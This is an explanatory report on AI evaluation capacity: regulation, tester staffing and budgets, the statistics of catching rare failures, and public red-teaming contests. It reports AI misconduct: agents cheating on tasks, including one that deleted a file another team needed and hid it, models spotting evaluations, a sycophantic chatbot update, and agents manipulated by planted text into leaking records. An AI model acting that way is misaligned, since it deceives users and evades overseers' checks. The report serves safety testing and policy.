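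It is still unclear how the plans will apply to generative AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device as of April 2026. In August the agency published a discussion paper that mentions the plans as one way to manage changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other ideas from the paper, including repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. The discussion paper isn't binding. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects formal policy could take several months to years.

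The plans suit changes that a manufacturer controls and can describe in advance. A company selling the hospital's chatbot could promise to test each new version of the chatbot's instructions against agreed targets, but would find it harder to describe the next version of a model that another company is still developing. The guidance also leaves open what happens if the manufacturer uses an AI model to judge which version is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change chosen this way.

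Such a plan would only partly have helped OpenAI. The requirement to assess all the changes together addresses what seems to have gone wrong in training. But OpenAI did test the combined model, and its tests did not measure sycophancy. The update would also have passed under a plan with no pass mark for sycophancy.

### Repeated tests by outsiders

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Its researchers run new releases through the tests and publish every result. They keep the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. They take new attacks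 from public competitions to break AI models, so the tests can keep up with some of what outsiders discover.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

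Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. A customer who switched from one Google model to another would therefore need new results, because the maker is a poor guide to the risk. The tracker makes these results easy to find, but they come from Gray Swan's tasks, not from tests inside customers' products. It also doesn't cover every model on every benchmark: only 20 models have a score for cheating, compared with 54 for resisting requests for help with chemical weapons. The hospital could use the tracker to choose a model or to learn that it should be cautious about a new version, but it would still have to test its own chatbot.

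### Does monitoring turn users into test subjects?

Some people object that testing after release experiments on the public. Patients in the Boston trial described earlier had a physician watching every conversation, but most people who got the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had not volunteered to be tested on and had no one watching over them.

The objection is a good argument against releasing a product too early, but a weak one against monitoring it after release. Users will run into any remaining faults whether or not anyone is looking for them. If OpenAI had not been monitoring, people would have used the sycophantic version for longer.

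Monitoring after release is a weak reason to test less beforehand when mistakes can cause serious harm. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. That would get useful devices to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to agree to it in practice. The exchange is easier to defend when mistakes are mild and staff can correct them quickly. It is harder to defend when a chatbot could miss a stroke, because rolling back the software a week later would not help that patient.

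The FDA is considering shadow deployment, one way to learn from real use without putting patients at much risk. The system runs alongside normal care but has no effect on it. The hospital's nurses would assess every patient as usual, and the chatbot's advice would go only to the testers, who could compare it with the nurses' assessments. But the testers couldn't see how patients would react to the advice, and Bean and colleagues found that much can go wrong at that point. Shadow deployment also saves the nurses no work while it lasts.

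After that, the hospital could let the chatbot draft answers for a nurse to approve. The hospital would tell patients about this and let them refuse. It could then drop the approval step for one kind of question at a time, once the nurses had gone long enough without finding a serious mistake.

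## How many testers are there, and what holds them back?

Public figures on testers come from individual organisations and measure different things, such as posts, employees or budgets, so they cannot be meaningfully added together. They do show that the specialised groups are small. People in these groups often complain less about staff numbers than about limited time, access and expertise, and the cost of running tests.

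### The Pentagon's test office

The most reliable figures are for the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees how the US armed services test weapons in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to eliminate any work the law didn't require and cut its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review for Congress, gives the number of authorised civilian positions before and after the order and the number of weapon programmes the office oversaw. The last two rows of the table show the ratio between positions and programmes.

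| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per position | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Programmes per position, without the front office and unassigned posts | 3.7 | 7.9 | 4.7 |

The ratios are approximate because the office's list is annual. The May column uses the total for fiscal year 2024, and the other two use the total for 2025.

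By January 2026 the office had 45 positions, half its earlier number, but the number of programmes per position had risen by less than a third because the office's list had shrunk by 92 programmes. With the old list, each position would have covered 5.9 programmes. Staff cuts are only one of several reasons GAO gives for the shorter list.

The cuts were also uneven across areas of expertise. The land warfare team went from 19 positions to 5, while the space and strategic weapons team went from 14 to 9. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had fewer secure rooms for classified work.

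GAO took these numbers from the office's records and judged them reliable, so they are a better guide than press headcounts. But they count authorised positions, including some administrative ones, and leave out military staff. Most of the programmes on the list are not AI programmes, and the office also oversees tests that other people run. The Pentagon's whole test and evaluation workforce had nearly 10,000 people in August 2025, about 80% of them civilians, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). Neither total shows how many people could test an AI system.

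### Government institutes and independent evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest public bodies that test advanced models. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in May. Not all staff test models, because the institute also researches ways to make AI safer, advises ministers and funds outside researchers.

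In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Its effect on staffing depends on how many years the money has to last. Over four years, for example, it would add £30 million a year, a little under half the current budget.

The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay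 Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. One director lasted a few days in April 2026 and the next a few months, and the head of its parent agency, NIST, is now filling in. In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. NIST lists a new draft guide from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people do things, with comments open until February 2027, so the Associated Press overstated the problem when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

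Independent evaluators are smaller still. METR's operating budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's nonprofit profile, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. That figure understates the resources behind its tests. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which those companies charge for their models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes successful hiring, some of it from leading PhD programmes. Some of the new employees had already worked for METR as contractors, so its capacity grew less than its headcount.

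Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn heads, was hiring in London and San Francisco this year. Its headcount would be a poor measure of testing capacity, because *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also describes teams that build monitoring products and work on policy. A single project is more informative. In November, Apollo described a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, tests and internal use, which amounts to up to 24 person-months of skilled work at one company.

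### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 some testers told Axios they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. A full red-teaming exercise can take several weeks, so a tester with five days can run the automated questions but has to leave out much of the work that needs human judgement.

Skilled testers can still find some things quickly. The New York Times reported that AISI's red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours of work on its safeguards. The institute also published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced it. But a short test is much better at finding a weakness than at ruling one out. If the red team had found nothing in six hours, the safeguards might still have failed on a second day of testing.

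The models' behaviour is also making test results slower to interpret. Chan told Axios that models cheat more on tests and increasingly learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. When a model scores well, a tester then has to read the record of what it did, look for signs of cheating, and perhaps repeat the test in a more realistic setting. The 30-day access window in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, would allow more time for this than a window of a few days.

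### What testers can reach

Outside testers usually send their questions to an unreleased model through an API, a connection between their software and the developer's. According to Axios, they often share a single connection with other testers. The developer limits how much they can send through it, so they quickly reach the limit and can't finish large tests before release, even if they hire more people.

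Even with a faster connection, testers would see only the model's answers. AISI gets early access to leading models, but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train them. That makes it harder to decide what to test. If the hospital's testers knew that the training data contained few elderly patients, for instance, they could write more test cases about that group.

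Apollo Research goes further and argues that outsiders need the same access as employees so that they can catch problems like the Hugging Face breach during development.

Even parts of the US government have struggled to get access. IFP, a think tank that wants a stronger CAISI, notes that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

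### People who know both testing and AI

When the Pentagon's central AI office was new, its head of testing, Jon Elliott, said that test experts had always been scarce in the department and that people who also understood AI were very hard to find. Harper, in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, reports that Elliott thought the department could get them by either recruiting AI specialists and teaching them how the military tests things, or teaching its existing testers how neural networks work.

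Both ways take time, because each group has habits to unlearn. Elliott's example was a truck that testers drive 5,000 miles around a track to see whether it is reliable. This works for an engine, which wears out as the miles add up, but a self-driving truck's software may handle every lap perfectly and then fail at the first junction that looks different. AI specialists, by contrast, may know why the software fails at the junction but not how soldiers will use the truck or what the army needs to know before it buys one.

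Elliott's remarks are several years old, and the department has trained people since then, but its standard training is slow compared with AI development. According to the 2025 workforce report, new testers have three years to earn the basic certificate and five for the next level. The department wants to supplement these with more specialised qualifications, but by July 2025 only one, on statistical methods for designing tests, was in use. Another 16 were in planning, design or development.

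Britain's AISI competes with AI companies for the same people. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, about £75,000 is the ordinary civil service salary and the rest is an allowance for technical skill. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. So a government can recruit excellent people on much lower pay, but it has to find people willing to accept it.

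Security rules shrink the pool further, because the same job requires a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that slow and restrictive clearance can keep foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified meetings, and that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. A bigger budget alone wouldn't remove these obstacles.

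### The price of a test

Researchers can make a benchmark of fixed questions much cheaper to run by using only a small fraction of them, which is often enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. Testing AI agents costs more because each task can involve hundreds of steps, and the agent uses tokens at every step.

The best public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on standard tasks and records what each run costs. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the company's community blog. That averages less than two dollars a run, but costs varied widely. Putting one agent through all the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829.

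The $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task, which can mislead because agents' results vary from run to run. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run succeeded on all eight runs only 25% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, that figure would be 0.6⁸, or under 2%. The agents must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which a single run can't reveal. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

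Spending more on an agent doesn't reliably get better results either. In one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40% of the tasks, while another completed 42% for $171. A tester who wants to know the best a model can do may have to pay to try several such set-ups.

The hardest tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet, which would have saved money but moved the test onto other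 people's computers.

### What a small budget misses

Testers can save money by stopping an agent after a set number of tokens, but then they may underestimate what it can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it has an 80% chance of completing. The best models' estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

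The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of the institute's exercises, an attack on a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have reported that current models couldn't do it.

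Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. A government that relied on tests with low limits would expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they probably will.

Using more tokens doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it breaks. A chatbot that advises patients gets no such feedback. The hospital can therefore test its chatbot's advice without paying for very long runs, though tests for hacking skills often require them.

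### Are money and access the real limits?

Some people who run or advise testing organisations think the main constraints are money and access, not the number of testers. METR's founder writes that recruiting depends partly on fundraising because pay at AI companies is rising fast (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). METR later hired successfully and credits this partly to generous donors, which fits that view. Chan thinks short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all follow from one problem, which is that companies give access voluntarily. On this view, more money and guaranteed access would soon bring in more testers and let the existing ones do more.

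The argument is strong for automated tests of the most capable models. Suppose a team wants to give a model 100 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens for each, and the team's share of the connection is 20 million tokens an hour. One attempt at every task could take 250 hours, or more than ten days. Eight attempts could take 83 days, and doubling the number of testers would not shorten that. Stopping each run as soon as its result is clear would save some of that time. Limiting each task to 2.5 million tokens would cut eight attempts to about four days, but the team would miss the abilities that AISI found at larger budgets.

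It is weaker for work that depends on human judgement. If each of the hospital's 500 written cases used 5,000 tokens, the whole set would use 2.5 million, as much as the smaller budget allowed for a single hacking task. But a clinician who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 42 hours. The hospital has all the access it needs to its own patients and nurses, but it struggles to find clinicians who can leave their other work.

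The Pentagon's test office is another counterexample. The law gives it a role in major weapon programmes, so it can see test results without having to stay on good terms with a company. Its capacity still fell when it lost staff. It regained 15 positions in about seven months, but new positions don't replace the knowledge of someone who spent years on armoured vehicles.

Better access can also increase the need for testers. Apollo's pilot took six evaluators at one company. If five companies each let in a team of that size year-round, the teams would need 30 people in total who understand training, can recognise deceptive behaviour and have no stake in the product. That is a large number for independent organisations with budgets of a few million dollars. For tests of the most capable models, money and access are probably tighter limits than staffing today, but a government that removed those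 two limits would soon run short of experienced testers.

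## How much can a given number of testers cover?

With more money and access, testers can hold more conversations with a chatbot, but there is a limit to what a given number of conversations can show. A short calculation roughly estimates that limit. Public exercises, in which hundreds or thousands of people try to make the same models fail, show where the calculation is too simple.

### The chance of seeing a failure

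Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. This is its failure rate, the probability that a use picked at random from a stated population goes wrong in a stated way. The rate would be different for another population, such as conversations with stroke patients, or another failure, such as a confusing answer.

Call the failure rate p. A random conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, meaning that one has no effect on the next, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

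1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 500 random conversations and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The hospital's testers would probably miss the chatbot's dangerous advice.

Testers don't know the failure rate in advance, so they usually need the formula in reverse, to find how high the rate could still be when they have seen no failures. They set (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean result, equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean conversations, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 500. At 1,000 conversations a day, that could still mean six dangerous ones a day.

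The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the testers knew about the chatbot beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the testers see one failure and to about 6.3/n if they see two. If they repair the fault, the chatbot is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero.

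### Ten testers for ten days

Ten testers who each hold 60 conversations a day for ten days will have 6,000 conversations. This estimate is generous, since it leaves only eight minutes per conversation in an eight-hour day and no time to write anything up. If the testers see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000. A popular chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has 6,000 conversations about every five seconds, and at that failure rate it would have 50,000 failures a day.

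The table applies the same formula to rarer and more common failures.

| Failure rate | Chance that 6,000 conversations reveal it | Conversations for a 95% chance | Tester-days | Failures a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 300 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 3,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 30,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 300,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
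| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |

The team is almost certain to see a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations, but is more likely to miss than catch one that happens once in 10,000. Catching the rarer failure with 95% probability takes about 500 tester-days, roughly what Apollo's six evaluators could have worked in their four months at OpenAI. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as much work. For a failure that happens once in a million conversations, ten testers working 220 days a year would need almost 23 years to reach the same probability.

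How much this matters depends on how severe the harm is and how many people use the system. In the hospital, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every three years. The hospital could accept that if the failure were a rude answer, but perhaps not if it were a missed stroke.

The calculation also counts only failures that the testers recognise. NIST (2025) met this problem in a pilot evaluation of AI applications that planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. In 111 of 741 judgements, annotators who read the conversations couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. Bad medical advice is probably harder to spot than a plot spoiler. If the hospital's testers recognised only half of the dangerous answers, they would need 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

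### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids the problem. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers repair faults still need far too much testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their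 failure rates to get a very low combined rate. But testers can't confirm independence at such low rates, and experiments had given reason to doubt it.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

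Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, and the same fleet could drive that in two months. A company can therefore learn quite soon whether its cars injure people unusually often, while the death rate stays uncertain for years.

### Fifty thousand combinations

So far the testers have looked for one kind of failure in one population. Coverage, the share of relevant situations, uses or failure types that a set of tests has examined, is a separate problem.

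Suppose a chatbot works in 50 languages, and its testers care about 20 areas of harm, such as fraud and self-harm. Conversations take ten forms, from a single question to an exchange over several days, and the chatbot can run with five combinations of tools, such as web search. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 5, or 50,000 situations. With 6,000 conversations, the ten testers can cover at most 12% of them, and only if they never repeat one.

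One conversation per situation is also very little testing, because a chatbot that fails half the time in a situation will pass a single try half the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-100 failure in each situation, testers would need about 15 million conversations, which would take more than 1,100 people working for a year.

Testers would not need to try everything if similar situations gave similar results, but a January 2026 exercise by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests that they can't rely on this across languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries had three hours to get secret data out of seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a language of their own country. In one of the four categories of attack, 22% of attempts succeeded in English and 53% in the other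 languages. Vietnamese testers solved the easy tasks in their own language within 30 minutes, but had much less success when they then tried Vietnamese messages on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Working in English, one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data from an application. When asked a simple question in Khmer, the same application revealed the data immediately. This is only one comparison, but a team that tested only in English would have badly misjudged how safe the application was for Cambodians.

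Random sampling can miss such a fault even when it is severe. Suppose one patient in 1,000 writes to the hospital's chatbot in Khmer, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fifth of those conversations. The failure rate across all patients is then 1 in 5,000. A random set of 6,000 conversations would include about six in Khmer, and the testers would have a 30% chance of seeing no failures. A Khmer speaker who held 60 test conversations in one day would almost certainly find the fault. But the hospital would have to suspect a problem with Khmer before assigning someone to look for it, and the result would not directly measure the failure rate for all patients.

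### Why the tenth tester finds less than the first

Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer studied how many people are needed to find the faults in a user interface. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), they proposed that if an interface has N faults and each tester finds any given fault with probability λ, then i testers will together find:

N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

This is the detection formula with testers in place of conversations. A typical value of λ in their data was 31%, so one tester finds 31% of the faults, five find 84% and ten find 98%. The second tester also sees 31% of the faults, but the first has already reported about a third of those, so the second adds only 21%. The tenth adds about 1%.

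The result has encouraged many designers to test with just five people, which can be sensible for finding common annoyances. It is less safe for serious rare faults, because an average of 31% can hide large differences between faults. Suppose a chatbot has 20 obvious faults, which each tester has a 31% chance of finding, and 80 obscure ones, which each tester has a 1% chance of finding. Five testers will find about 17 of the obvious faults and four of the obscure ones. Ten will find nearly all the obvious faults and about eight obscure ones. A hundred testers will still miss almost 30 of the obscure faults. After the tenth tester, the project team may think there is little left to find, because most new reports repeat old ones.

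Testers who resemble each other reach this point sooner. One person tends to keep trying similar things, so 600 conversations by one tester reveal less than 600 by different people. The standard correction in survey statistics is to divide the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per tester and ρ measures how alike one tester's results are. Even if ρ is 0.01, the 6,000 conversations by ten testers are only as informative as about 860 independent ones. If 100 testers held 60 conversations each, the total would be equivalent to about 3,800.

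Similar backgrounds have the same effect across a whole team. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* describes a public search for harmless-looking requests that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. In the first round, in 2023, people submitted about 1,500 examples. More than 70% of the participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. More participants from the same places would have added examples without filling that gap, so the organisers held a second round in sub-Saharan Africa and ran recruitment events there.

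### What happens when thousands of people try

These arguments favour large and varied groups. The best-known attempt to assemble one was at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Over two and a half days, visitors tried to make eight language models fail at 21 challenges. *Generative Red Team Challenge* gives the organisers' initial counts of people, conversations and accepted finds.

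Gray Swan, the company behind the public tracker of model safety described earlier, later ran two larger contests with AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, which lasted about a month in spring 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents break their rules in simulated jobs, for example by revealing a patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week follow-up with $40,000 in prizes. In that contest, participants could only plant text in material the agent would read, such as an email, and the agent's reply to its user had to give no sign that anything was wrong.

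| | DEF CON 2023 | Agent contest 2025 | Follow-up contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,244 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| Challenges or scenarios | 21 | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 17,469 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Finds | 2,702 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per person | 8 | about 900 | 585 |
| Attempts per find | 6 | 29 | 31 |

The last row doesn't show that models became five times safer after 2023, partly because the DEF CON challenges included getting a model to do a sum wrong. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions for that challenge. An attempt at DEF CON was also a whole conversation, averaging about nine messages.

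Crowd testing is very cheap per attempt. Prize money in the 2025 contest came to less than ten cents per attempt, not counting the cost of the platform, the models and the judging. Ten testers each making 60 attempts per working day would need more than 13 years to match the contest's 1.8 million. That many attempts showed clearly that every model repeatedly broke its rules in every type of task.

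The DEF CON crowd was large but spread thinly, with an average of about 100 conversations per model on each challenge. Participants also favoured some challenges over others. They spent 2,350 conversations trying to get a hidden credit card number, but only 275 trying to get false information about citizens' rights that might change how someone votes or defends themselves in court. Those 275 conversations, spread evenly over eight models, come to about 34 each. If a model had passed all 34, its failure rate could still have been about 9%. A challenge that covered every language other than English got 414 conversations in total.

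OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary in which the organisers say that data on this scale are useful for identifying systemic harms rather than unlikely ones. The formula leads to the same conclusion. The organisers also had trouble comparing the models because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete products with extra safeguards.

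In the follow-up contest, the number of finds rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end. This may still be consistent with the theory of diminishing returns, because the organisers counted successful attempts, and many of those exploited the same weakness. For example, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers deleted exact copies, but that doesn't remove near-copies like these. The count of finds can therefore keep rising steadily while the number of distinct weaknesses found levels off.

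A better measure is how many different scenarios a model failed in. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the follow-up, failed in 13 of 37 scenarios across about 12,000 attempts. If participants divided their effort evenly, each scenario got about 320 attempts. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of similar attempts could still succeed in each of the 24 scenarios where the model never failed.

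### What the crowds missed

Participants looked for what the organisers asked for. None of the three contests offered a prize for showing that a model flatters its users, so even a large crowd could have missed the fault in OpenAI's sycophantic update. The follow-up contest let the agent take only one turn after reading the planted text, which ruled out attacks that build up over a longer exchange. Most of its models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, although people often use such models with it on. But attacking was easier in the contest than in real use, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger.

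Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming concentrates on models. Gray Swan's contests partly address this because participants attacked agents that had tools, although the tools and the users were simulated. A contest like this might show the hospital that its chatbot can leak records, but it wouldn't show that frightened patients leave out symptoms, as they did in the study by Bean and colleagues.

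Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues proposed in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (October 2025) that public bodies regularly organise such exercises. They argue that companies' red teams are too uniform and rely too much on the companies' own lists of harms, and that the public would supply more varied testers. They also think the exercises would help small companies that can't afford red teams.

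Three exercises held in 2024 give some evidence of how much a given number of testers can cover. The first, part of the NIST pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then invited some of the highest scorers to a second exercise at a security conference near Washington. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 people there found 139 new ways to make systems misbehave in two days. The third was the first Singapore exercise, in which experts from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes in four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports more than 1,000 successful prompts from the event itself, before over 300 people took part online.

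These results support the claim that varied groups find many faults quickly. They are much weaker evidence of coverage, which Kennedy and colleagues describe as the main aim of red teaming. Their paper does not give the number of attempts for any exercise. If 40 people got 139 finds from 500 attempts, the systems were very weak, but if they made 50,000 attempts, almost all of them failed. Organisers who want to show what a crowd has covered need to record every attempt and the areas where people looked and found nothing.

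### Attackers don't sample at random

The detection formula applies to users who run into a failure by chance. An attacker searches for one, learns from each attempt and can repeat whatever works. Suppose only one message in a million makes the hospital's chatbot reveal another patient's records. Ordinary patients will almost never send it, but a thief who has found it can send it every day. So even if testers find no failures in random conversations, that result doesn't set an upper limit on how often attackers will succeed.

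Skilled testers can use the same advantage. After the 2025 contest, the organisers selected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of tasks with one attack per task, and most did so in nearly all tasks with ten. A tester who starts with a good collection of past attacks can learn more in an afternoon than a beginner can in weeks, at least about the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

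Ability also varies widely between people. The winner at DEF CON had 21 accepted finds, while the average participant had just over one. In Singapore this year, every tester solved at least one task in English and one in their own language, but only six solved all of them. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. For a team of ten, the testers' skill may matter more than adding an eleventh person.

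Some successful attacks are more useful to find than others. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that beat one of the weakest models never worked on Opus. A tester who spends a week on the most resistant system may find only one successful attack, but that attack is likely to reveal a weakness in many other systems.

All this makes success rates in contests hard to interpret. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rate is meaningful only if researchers say which attacks it covers, under what conditions, and what counts as success. The paper compares careless use of these rates to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other. For instance, one team may report how often a single attempt works, and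 another how often at least one of 50 attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the first team will report 5% and the second 92% for the same model.

OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when participants had already practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have made it look weaker than it was. If the hospital wants to choose between two models by their success rates, people of similar skill should attack both, with the same number of tries and the same judge.

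### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

For ordinary use, testers can sometimes do better than the rule of three. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a pass-or-fail result leaves out information. A question that got a safe answer today might get a dangerous one once in 10,000 tries. If testers estimate that probability for each question, they can see how close the worst questions are to causing a failure before one occurs.

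When questions have different failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula. In practice, a few bad questions often account for most of the risk, so the forecast depends on how bad the worst question in a much larger set would be.

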